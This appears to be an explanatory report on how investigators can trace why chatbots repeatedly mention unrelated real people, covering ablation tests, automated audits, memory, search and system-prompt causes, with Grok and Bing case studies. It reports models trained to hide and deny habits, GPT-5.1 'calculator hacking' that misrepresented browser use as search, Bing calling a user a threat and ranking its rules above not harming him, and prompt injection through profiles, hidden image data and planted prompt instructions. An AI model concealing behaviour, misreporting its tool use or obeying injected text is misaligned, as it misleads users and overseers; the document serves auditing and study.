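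Ideally, removing an input changes nothing else. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of inserting the word "secretly" into a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, so that any change in the model's answer can be attributed to that word. Switching off search is much less precise, because the answers may also become shorter or less local. A more precise test leaves search on and replaces the deputy mayor's name in the retrieved page with an invented one. If the chatbot starts naming the invented person, the page is the source.

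### Who can run which tests

How much an investigator can find out depends on their access. In this table, an outsider is a journalist, a researcher or the person named; the operator is the company that runs the chatbot; and the developer is the company that trained the model. The operator and developer are often the same company.

| Test | Outsider | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the mention rate in the public product | Yes, usually in small samples | Yes | Yes |
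| Switch off memory or search | If the settings allow it | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the system prompt | Only by using the model without the product | Yes | Yes |
| Add inputs to a bare model | If the developer sells direct access, and with guessed inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Search real users' conversations | Only public collections | Its own product's | Its own products' |
| Examine the weights or training data | Only if they are public | Only if they are public | Yes |

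An outsider can show that a chatbot keeps bringing up a particular person, and can sometimes rule out memory or search as the cause, but can rarely prove which line of a private system prompt is responsible. An operator that rents its model from another company can rule out its own prompt and search system, but then has to ask the developer about the weights.

Companies could let outsiders learn more from chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked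 there produced misleading categories when applied to the Claude conversations. Such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

### Asking the chatbot why

Asking the chatbot why it named the deputy mayor can't replace these tests, because its answer is not evidence of the cause. Grok's explanations of its posts in July 2025 weren't evidence either. When X briefly suspended Grok's account the following month, Grok gave users at least three contradictory reasons, Gizmodo reported. According to Vice, Musk said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

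A suspension happens outside the model, so Grok could hardly have had information about it. A model's explanations of its own output are also unreliable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, which takes the earlier answer as input and may never involve whatever caused that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models' outputs vary from run to run, so a single explanation is weak evidence even of what the model would say next time.

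*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and with the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. It also found some highly misleading explanations, including one from Claude Opus 4.5 about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians.

A chatbot's explanation for mentioning someone can suggest what to test first. If the chatbot says the name came from a newspaper page, the investigator can check whether that page was in the context, remove it and run the prompts again. A denial can't rule anything out, because training can teach a model to deny things. One group of researchers trained a model to do this to test automated audits.

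### Looking for a name nobody has reported

All of these tests are easier when you already suspect a particular name. Finding an unknown name means searching a huge number of answers, and researchers have begun to automate this search.

One approach is to have an AI system interview the chatbot. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit it. An investigating program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied text openings and showed the investigating program how the tested model continued them.

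The program reliably found habits that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. A name mentioned in 0.3% of answers would be much harder to find, because a sample of 100 answers has only about a one-in-four chance of including it, and a single mention would not look like a pattern.

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) makes rare behaviours easier to find by blending the model's normal next-word probabilities with those it produces when instructed to show the behaviour. This beat ordinary sampling in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The investigator has to specify the behaviour first, so the method is better for testing a suspected name than for finding an unknown one. Because it pushes the model towards the behaviour, the number of mentions it finds is not a measure of how often the model normally mentions the person.

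If the name is in the weights, developers can also try light fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows what triggers it. That result comes from controlled settings, and no one has yet properly compared the method with other kinds of audit.

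Another approach is to test a new model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues kept the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next answer, and searched the results for unfamiliar faults. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. When they applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, they found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. They aimed to detect any new fault that occurred in at least about 0.003% of answers, or one in 33,000, which is a hundredth of the deputy mayor's rate in the worked example.

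The replay was again less reliable when tools were involved. It predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the replay did not match the live product closely enough. It could similarly underestimate how often a name comes up if that depends on search. OpenAI also removed identifiable information from the conversations before using them, so a name that came from earlier messages might be missing from the new answers, although one stored in the weights could still appear.

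Users' reactions are another clue. For *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, work out whether the chatbot had caused it, and group the faults they found. The chatbot was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations as in others. This method might catch users who reply "Who is that?", but it would miss the many who ignore an out-of-place name.

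Analysing the logs directly conflicts with privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and another step describes the groups. Clio drops groups with too few users and removes private details at several stages. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and in a test on artificial conversations it identified the correct topics with 94% accuracy. But it would probably file the lentil conversation under cooking and leave out the deputy mayor, since one of its instructions is "do not include any proper nouns" (quoted in *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

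Anthropic Insights can also tally answers to fixed questions. A company could ask whether the chatbot named a person who had nothing to do with the request, worded so that "no" is an easy answer. The tally would show how often this happens without revealing who the people are.

To recover the names themselves, a company could adapt a technique from Urania, a Google system that offers *differential privacy*. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system releases. If two sets of conversations differ by a single conversation, the probability of any result from one set can be at most e^ε times its probability from the other, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. In one version of Urania, a model picks three to five keywords from each conversation. The system then releases only keywords that enough conversations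 share, and it adds random noise when selecting them.

Urania uses keywords to describe topics. To find fixations, the company would instead extract people's names from the chatbot's answers, leaving out any that the user had already mentioned, and compare the released names with those from an earlier version. It would also need to count each user only once, so that someone whose chatbot brought up a former partner every day couldn't push that partner's name onto the list. *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* (2026) studies this form of the problem, in which each user contributes a set of items from a list that nobody knows in advance. The threshold can let through a name that reaches thousands of unrelated users while almost certainly excluding one from a single person's private life.

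Differential privacy protects the users in the logs but not the real people named on the resulting list. The chatbot may have been accusing those people of something, so the company should restrict who can see the list and keep the accusations out of it.

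## Names that arrive in threads, profiles, memories and search results

Suppose an investigator removes everything from the context except the lentil question, and the deputy mayor's name no longer appears in the answer. Then something in the removed text was needed to produce the name, possibly a stranger's post, the user's profile, a saved memory or a search result. None of these has anything to do with lentils, so it isn't obvious why the model would use them.

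### Why a model uses text it doesn't need

A model splits its context into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each new token from all the earlier ones. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model makes its prediction. Each head gives every earlier token a weight:

weight of token p = e^(s_p) ÷ (the sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j)

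Here s_p is a score for how strongly the head responds to token p. The weights add up to 1, and every token gets some weight, however small, because e^s is never zero. Any weight on a headline about a parking contract therefore leaves less for the question.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced the consequences inside five small open models. In their running example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and adding a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The odds of a word depend exponentially on its score, so if the scores of all other words stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" would fall to about a third of their original value in the first case and about a tenth in the second.

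The models' early layers added related information to every word, including "Computers" as well as "Germany". Some attention heads then copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the point of prediction, even when nothing in the question matched them. Heads that select for a particular kind of answer, such as a city after "capital", gave little attention to the sentence about computers. But a few others, which the researchers call intrusion heads, moved part of their attention from the question to that sentence. They added content related to computers and contributed less support for "Berlin". When the researchers blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text, the models regained an average of 57% of the accuracy they had lost to such text in four tests.

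The copying matters most for names. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give a higher score to a token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is random. A deputy mayor's name in the context is therefore slightly more likely to appear in the answer, even when it is irrelevant. The increase will seldom be enough to put the name into a recipe, but a popular chatbot answers so many recipe questions that this may still happen occasionally.

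Larger models resist distraction better on average, but their accuracy on individual questions can still change a lot. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any test, but only because some questions became much harder and others much easier, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Among the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by as much as 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for random variation. Random web pages also caused this instability, and longer irrelevant text tended to make it worse.

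The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. A web page that pushes a name into one chatbot's answers may therefore have no effect on another's, and a good overall score on a standard test can't rule out context contamination. Training also matters. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, irrelevant documents cut scores on a factual test by 30–40%, and training on questions accompanied by such documents reduced the loss to 10%.

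All these experiments measured wrong answers. None counted how often a person's name leaked from the context into an answer, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it happens.

### Threads

In a thread, each of the chatbot's replies becomes part of the context for the next, so the subject and tone can build up. That happened when users drew Grok into increasingly violent posts about Will Stancil. *No, Grok, No*, a July 2025 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a less violent example. It began with a viral post saying that films are almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". A user asked Grok what there was to know, and Grok replied with complaints about political bias in Hollywood. Another asked whether this was true, and Grok said it was. A third asked whether "a particular group" was responsible, and Grok answered with an antisemitic claim about Jewish studio executives.

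None of the users' quoted posts had named that group. The thread led the model toward the group, but the name came from the model's weights or a web search. The same could happen with a person. If ten posts complain about corruption at an unnamed town hall, the eleventh could lead a chatbot to name the deputy mayor. Removing the thread would stop the mention, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the thread had contained the name. The investigator could check by searching the thread for it.

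Mowshowitz points out that messages to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, which a screenshot doesn't show. He quotes a user called Pliny the Liberator, whom Grok tagged "out of nowhere" in somebody else's thread, referring to a trick Pliny had played on it earlier that day. The post contained an image with encoded data, made with a tool Pliny had written. When Pliny asked for an explanation, Grok said the image had reminded it of the wording of his profile.

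This looks like an unprompted mention of a real user, but the image could have contained his name in hidden text, and Grok's explanation isn't evidence of the cause. An investigator would need the original post and image file to check. Even if nothing was hidden in them, this would be a single mention and not a fixation.

### Profiles and account data

X users write their own profiles, and in August 2026 some used them to get Grok to post abuse of Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026), they asked Grok to repeat the text in their profiles, and it posted a baseless accusation and a violent slogan under its own name. The posts spread widely.

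This wasn't fixation, because the users had asked for the text. It shows that Grok could access profile text and would repeat it without checking it, but not that the text affects answers when nobody asks for it. Testing that would require putting an invented name in the profiles of some test accounts but not others, then asking Grok about an unrelated topic, such as soup, from every account.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, this time varying the user's identity. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the email address of the user's Anthropic account into the context. The researchers wanted to know whether this changed answers that were unrelated to who was asking. They invented or collected details for 280 users in four equal groups: prominent people in AI, people with ordinary names at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields,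 and members of the general public. They attached each user's details to 100 items in each of several tasks. For example, Claude had to estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, mark another answer out of ten, or respond to a request that might be harmful.

Claude's answers to prominent people in AI were slightly less confident than its answers to the general public. Its estimate of its chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 percentage points lower, and its marks were 0.11 points lower. The differences were much bigger for some people. When a borderline request appeared to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than with an average member of the public. With another prominent researcher, it was suspicious 14 percentage points more often.

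The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users across 24 models from several companies, and 22 of the models gave her less confident answers. When they repeated the full experiment with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the largest shifts came from different people, so the favoured or disfavoured names seem to vary between models.

This shows that a few words of account data can connect with what a model learned about somebody in training and change an answer on an unrelated subject. It isn't fixation, because these people were the users and their names didn't need to appear in the answers. Zhong and colleagues found the effect by changing the name and keeping everything else the same. A test that only counts names would miss it, and so would reading the model's written reasoning, which explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials.

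### Saved memories

Memory features routinely give chatbots personal details that are irrelevant to a new conversation. *PersistBench* tested how often such details affect the answers. Each of its 200 test cases combined a question with a list of memories, some from an unrelated part of the user's life. Each of 18 models answered each question three times, and failed the case if an irrelevant memory clearly affected even one answer.

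The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18%, Gemini 3 Pro in 59.5% and Grok 4 in 86%. These rates are far higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers had searched for combinations likely to cause failures. When they shuffled the memories between test cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer.

*OP-Bench*, which scores answers from 0 to 100 on how well they avoid unnecessary personal references, shows that results depend heavily on the memory system. On questions unrelated to anything the user had talked about, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 with no memory, 77.6 with a simple system that fetched old text, and 38.0 with a more elaborate one that summarised it. Models gave memory text more than twice as much attention as the question, even after the researchers adjusted for its length. This fits the explanation from attention weights, although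 the models were older and mostly smaller than the best current ones.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, also found that irrelevant memories interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants. Having the model reason about whether a memory was relevant before using it improved results and resolved 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a large commercial assistant.

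Reports from users are more vivid but much less reliable. An undated article, *Gemini's Memory Feature Keeps Injecting Bizarre Responses Into Conversations*, describes a user who had once mentioned being vegetarian and later got dietary facts in an answer about a septic tank. Another had asked about their car's horn, and Gemini then kept mentioning the make of the car, even in baking recipes. A third asked about pronunciation and got a repeated remark about a child's death, which Gemini attributed to old contacts and conversations. The article doesn't identify any of these users. The third case might not involve memory, since the only evidence that it does is Gemini's own explanation.

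Minton (2026), in *CAAC*, describes the best-known Claude case, in which a podcaster said that Anthropic was secretly sabotaging his account and posted answers in which Claude enthusiastically agreed. Minton thinks the suspicion kept coming back because of Claude's memory. The podcaster complained, Claude sympathised, and the product saved a summary of the exchange, so his next conversation started with the suspicion already in the context. Another user gave the same diagnosis and advised him to turn the memory feature off. Doing so would have been a simple test of the diagnosis, but Minton doesn't report that anyone tried it.

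If Minton is right, memory can amplify a mention as well as preserve it. Suppose a user once told a chatbot about a painful break-up with someone called Daniel. Months later the chatbot mentions Daniel in an answer about holidays, and the user replies angrily. The product may then save another note about Daniel, so his name appears twice in the context of the next conversation. A user who writes "stop talking about Daniel" could also make the problem worse if the product saves the instruction with his name in it.

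Daniel never agreed to any of this, can't see the notes, and may not use the product at all. Turning off memory would help, but only the user can do it. The harm to him is small as long as the answers stay private, but it becomes more serious if the chatbot is writing something for other people. A sentence about Daniel in a draft email to a shared friend, or in a job reference, could reach people who know him before the user notices it.

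PersistBench includes memories about intimate relationships, which intruded on questions about private thoughts in more than half of cases. It also identifies a fault in which the model applies the user's characteristics to someone else in a similar position. For example, a user with a history of debt might ask for advice about a friend's mortgage and get an answer that treats the friend as a bad risk. This could harm the friend even though the user, not the chatbot, brought them up. Chatbots are gaining access to more of these details because companies' memory tools can also draw on search histories and social media feeds, as CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes.

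### How search results get into the context

Memory mostly brings in people the user knows, while search can bring in anyone, including the same person for many users. Usually, the model turns the user's message into a search query, a search engine ranks the matching documents, and the software puts the highest-ranked ones into the context.

A name can enter at the first stage if the model adds something to the question, such as the user's home town or, in a case described below, the name of the company's owner. In the second stage, many search engines turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measure how nearly they point in the same direction:

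similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the document's. A score near 1 means that the two are about similar things, but the document may not answer the question. *OP-Bench* included questions that only appeared to concern the user's interests. To answer them, one memory system fetched entries that had an average similarity of about 80% but were the wrong ones to use.

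Search on a social network may also favour recent or popular posts. Suppose a search engine adds a tenth of the base-10 logarithm of a post's likes to its similarity to the query. A useful post about bus fares with a similarity of 0.80 and 10 likes scores 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.90. A joke about the deputy mayor's bus pass with a similarity of 0.60 and 100,000 likes scores 0.60 + 0.5 = 1.10, so it ranks first.

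Repetition makes this worse. If the context has room for ten posts and eight of the highest-ranked ones repeat the same joke, only two can be about fares. Software can easily remove exact copies, but people who join in with a joke usually reword it. The deputy mayor's name then appears in the context eight times, and each appearance gives the attention heads another chance to copy it.

Even one such post may do a lot of damage if it looks relevant. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested a very small Llama model on factual questions with long contexts that mixed easily ignored passages with "hard distractors", which are more likely to mislead it. In the longest contexts, the model answered 55.5% of questions correctly with no hard distractors, 35.0% when they made up 1% of the passages, and 24.0% when they made up 80%. A much larger model would probably do better, but the pattern suggests that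 removing most of the misleading posts may not prevent most of the errors they cause.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In the clearest example of a search bringing in a person, the name enters at the first stage, the query. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before giving its own. An Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, reported that the behaviour surprised some experts. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked Grok about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

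Grok 4 showed users a log of its reasoning and searches, so this case is unusually well documented. Simon Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The term "from:elonmusk" limits results to Musk's account, so the search could return only his posts, however they were ranked.

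The behaviour depended on the subject and the wording. Grok looked for Musk's views when asked about immigration and abortion, but not when asked for the best type of mango. When asked whom "one" should support rather than whom "you" support, it consulted a range of sources and set out arguments on both sides. In tests by the news agency AFP, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, most answers didn't cite Musk. When AFP asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok looked at polls, then searched Musk's posts and found no mention of it. Grok still compared one candidate's policies with "Elon's vision", because Musk's name was already in its reasoning.

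Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but didn't tell it to consult Musk. Willison attributed the behavior to Grok "knowing" that xAI made it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treating Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. xAI later gave much the same account, saying that when asked what it "thought", Grok inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner and searched for their positions. The change from "you" to "one" supports this explanation, since Grok no longer needed to have an opinion and the searches for Musk's views stopped. This is close to an ablation, though users did it informally and on few questions.

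xAI made two changes to the system prompt. By 13 July it had added an instruction not to form opinions automatically from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular. A comment in the prompt said that the company was also working on a fix to the underlying model. By 15 July a new version told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's headline attributes the claim that the searches had stopped to xAI, and the article doesn't include a test of the new prompt.

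The repair also put Musk's name into the context of every conversation that used this prompt. That drawback is probably small compared with the benefit of stopping the searches, but anyone checking the repair should look for extra mentions of Musk in answers about unrelated subjects, such as mangoes, as well as in answers about immigration.

Whether the original behaviour counts as fixation depends on the question. It resembles fixation in that users asked for Grok's opinion, not Musk's, and Musk came up for many of them. But he comments publicly on many of these subjects, and nobody published how often another chatbot mentioned him. The case is much stronger evidence of how a name can enter a conversation than of fixation.

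In an earlier case, search results changed how Microsoft's Bing chatbot treated someone. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published some of the chatbot's confidential instructions on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his posts and described him as a threat to its security. In one exchange it told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Von Hagen had asked about himself, so the mention was prompted, and he was the only user involved. The chatbot's hostility depended on what the search had found. A chatbot that retrieves posts about its own faults may also retrieve the names of the people who reported them.

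### Which people a search leads a chatbot to name

Those examples concern people already connected with the chatbot. Żatuchin (2026) looked more broadly in *Who Gets Named*, asking four chatbots with web search to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. The prompts, written in English or the local language, covered cities in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. Each model answered 120 prompts five times on 24 July 2026, giving 2,400 answers. Żatuchin then used software designed to find the names of individual professionals and exclude companies named after people.

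About a quarter of the answers, 25.8%, named an individual. The models differed widely:

| Model | Answers naming an individual | Odds ratio compared with Gemini | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.3% | 1 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.8% | 3.51 | 2.80 to 4.41 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 34.0% | 8.61 | 7.00 to 10.61 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.0% | 11.29 | 9.19 to 13.87 |

In the raw percentages, Grok named people about four times as often as Gemini. Its odds of naming someone, meaning the probability that it did divided by the probability that it didn't, were about six times Gemini's. The ratio of 11.29 also compares odds rather than frequencies, and it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for country, profession, language and differences between individual prompts.

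The chatbots in this study differed a great deal in how readily they named private individuals, so an investigator who uses Gemini's base rate to judge Grok could mistake a general tendency to name people for a fault involving one person. The results can't show that Grok is more prone to fixation, because everyone in the study was asking for a recommendation and none of the mentions were unprompted.

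Żatuchin had also compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn. The chatbots named only 26 of them, and one person accounted for 21.9% of those mentions. But the list included only a small fraction of all the people the chatbots named, so mentions may not be as concentrated in general.

The study also found that searches sometimes returned results for a different city with the same name. Questions about Warsaw brought up car dealers in Warsaw, Indiana, and questions about Dublin brought up businesses in Dublin, Ohio. In answers about Warsaw, Poland, 4.7% of citations led to local businesses in the Indiana city. For Vilnius and Tallinn, which have no American namesake, the figure was under 0.2%. For Ireland, 23 of the 119 answers that initially seemed to name a professional relied on American people or businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol often asked which city the user meant, while the other models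 answered without asking.

A similar mix-up between people could make a chatbot keep bringing up someone with no connection to the subject. If a celebrity chef shares a name with a deputy mayor, recipe searches might repeatedly fetch pages about the deputy mayor. The chatbot would then mention the politician in an answer about soup, and removing the search results would stop it.

There are several reasons to be cautious about Żatuchin's figures. He sells services that measure how visible people and companies are to AI, although some of the results he reports weaken his sales argument. In a check against his list, the software found only about 62% of the names, so the true rates are probably higher. All 2,400 answers came from one day, and answers to the same prompt were so similar that the full set carried about as much information as 407 independent answers. Some answers, mostly from GPT-5.6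 Sol, cited no sources.

### Has a trending post ever been shown to cause a fixation?

Nobody has publicly shown that trending posts caused a chatbot to keep bringing up a real person. The closest case is Grok 4's invented surname, which xAI traced to a viral meme about Grok's behaviour the day before the model's release. This is plausible because people had just posted that name widely, and a search for Grok's surname would have returned little else. But this is xAI's own account, without published search results or a test with the meme removed, and the name didn't belong to a real person.

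The Cindy Steinberg episode also fits the idea, since her name was spreading on X while Grok was using it. One user quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that, two days earlier, xAI had removed lines from Grok's system prompt that urged caution about posts on X and web search results. That could have made Grok more likely to rely on whatever was popular. Grok could equally have taken the name from the threads where people were discussing it, and Mowshowitz suspected that fine-tuning partly caused Grok's wider behaviour that day. Żatuchin's results don't support social media as a general source of names, because answers that named someone took a smaller share of their citations from social networks than answers that didn't. But he studied estate agents and insurance brokers, who seldom trend on social media.

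A convincing demonstration would run the removal and invented-name tests on the posts that the search returned. If trending posts were the cause, the mention rate in the public product should also rise and fall with the trend. An operator could do this from its logs in a day or two, but an outsider would have to save the search results while the name was still trending, and few people think to do that before the posts are gone.

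## Names and subjects pushed by the system prompt

Most of the system prompt stays the same across conversations, while threads, memories and search results vary. If an operator adds a line about the deputy mayor, every new conversation will contain it, and the model's training makes the model likely to follow it. At Grok's volume in late 2025, a line that caused a stray mention in one of every thousand English replies would have produced about 200 such mentions a day.

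A fault of this kind starts suddenly, when the new prompt goes live. Unrelated users get the same points in nearly the same words, because all the answers draw on the same sentence. When someone deletes the line, the fault stops almost at once, with no retraining. A fault in the weights usually appears with a new model and lasts until the company replaces that model. These signs are only suggestive, since a company can also withdraw a faulty model overnight, and weights alone can produce very repetitive output, as with the stock character Elias.

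Parts of a system prompt can also vary between users. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, so an attacker could plant instructions that took effect only for a particular person or country. A faulty line that depended on such details would reach fewer people and be harder to notice.

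### Grok and South Africa

The clearest case of a system prompt causing a fixation involves a subject, not a person. On 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the baseless claim that there is a plot to exterminate white South Africans. xAI later said someone had changed the prompt at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

When a baseball podcast asked Grok for Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then discussed attacks on South African farmers, 404 Media reported. Grok responded to a video of a kitten playing with water with a lecture on the same subject, according to DiResta in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. When a user asked for pirate talk, Grok changed the subject but continued to talk like a pirate, Madison365 reported. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is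 this true?" and got an answer about white genocide, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

Many of the replies had disappeared by late Wednesday afternoon, and the behaviour had stopped by Thursday. That day, Nolan and Smith asked Grok about the claim directly, and it called the claim widely debunked (*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, 2025).

Grok's replies about HBO, baseball and the video game Fortnite used very similar wording, and all mentioned the protest song "Kill the Boer", attacks on farms and the courts' view. Golbeck took this as a sign that someone had "hard-coded" the answer, since a chatbot's output normally varies.

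It is less clear how often this happened. Golbeck said that it hardly mattered what users asked, but when Gizmodo (2025) tested Grok on the Wednesday, some questions got ordinary answers. The Daily Beast reported that NBC News had found more than 20 posts on the subject in reply to unrelated questions. That is a minimum count, and it can't be converted to a rate because nobody published how many replies NBC had checked. The start time also depends on xAI's statement that the change was made early on Wednesday. Nolan and Smith wrote on Thursday that users had noticed the pattern over "the last few days", which doesn't fit that statement, though most other reports describe a few hours on Wednesday.

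### Three explanations

Before xAI commented, outside experts had only the chatbot's replies as evidence. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that xAI was probably placing text about South Africa in front of users' messages. He argued that changing the weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. The argument about time is stronger. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment altered the inside of a model and affected its answers on every subject, so irrelevant replies don't rule out a change to the weights.

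Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the system prompt, but he suggested fine-tuning as an alternative. If xAI had trained Grok on new example answers about South Africa, the model might have *overfitted*, or applied the new pattern far too widely. That could explain why the answers were repetitive and irrelevant. It does not so easily explain why the behaviour ended so quickly, unless xAI went back to an earlier copy of the model.

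The third possibility was that Grok had picked up a trending topic. The United States had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, and Musk was posting about it. A search prompted by a vague question like "is this true?" might well return popular posts about South Africa. But a search about HBO's name should mostly return pages about HBO, and Grok didn't bring up other popular subjects in the same way.

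Grok's own explanations matched two of these theories. Its explanation to Nolan and Smith was that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. Its later explanation, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), was that a fine-tuning update had given too much weight to a topic popular on X. The second, more technical-sounding explanation is almost certainly wrong.

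Late on Thursday, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This explanation fits the uniform wording of Grok's replies and how quickly they stopped, and xAI is unlikely to have invented a story in which its staff could secretly change its chatbot's politics. But xAI didn't publish the line or name the person responsible. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the line told Grok to raise the subject everywhere or only told it what to say when asked, in which case the model applied it far too broadly. Golbeck assumed the latter. The difference matters for real people because an operator could write a harmless-looking line about how to answer questions on a deputy mayor, and the chatbot might then mention the deputy mayor when users ask for soup recipes.

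### Which promises xAI kept

xAI promised three measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

xAI has partly kept the first promise. It published prompts on GitHub that same Thursday. Two months later, it blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line in the prompt, but Willison checked the history of the published versions and found that the line had never been in them. Staff were updating the repository by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, including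 the prompt for the Grok account on X. Yet in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its user-facing chat systems, which suggests that he either overlooked xAI's repository or no longer thought it counted. The repository was still online in September 2026, though nobody outside xAI can confirm that the published prompts are the ones in use.

The review checks are harder to assess. Members of Congress asked about them in the U.S. Senate letter in July 2025, after the second failure. That failure began with an update to what xAI called an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A rule requiring review of every prompt edit could miss a change elsewhere in the code that alters which instructions reach the model.

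The monitoring team may well exist, but it hasn't prevented further incidents. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't switch off Grok's text replies until after three in the afternoon. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, according to *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

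### The lines behind the July posts

xAI's account of the July failure is more informative, because the company ran ablations and named the lines it held responsible. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The ablations pointed to three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes:

1. Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
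3. Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. xAI said the instruction on tone in particular made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. It didn't say what effect each of the other two lines had.

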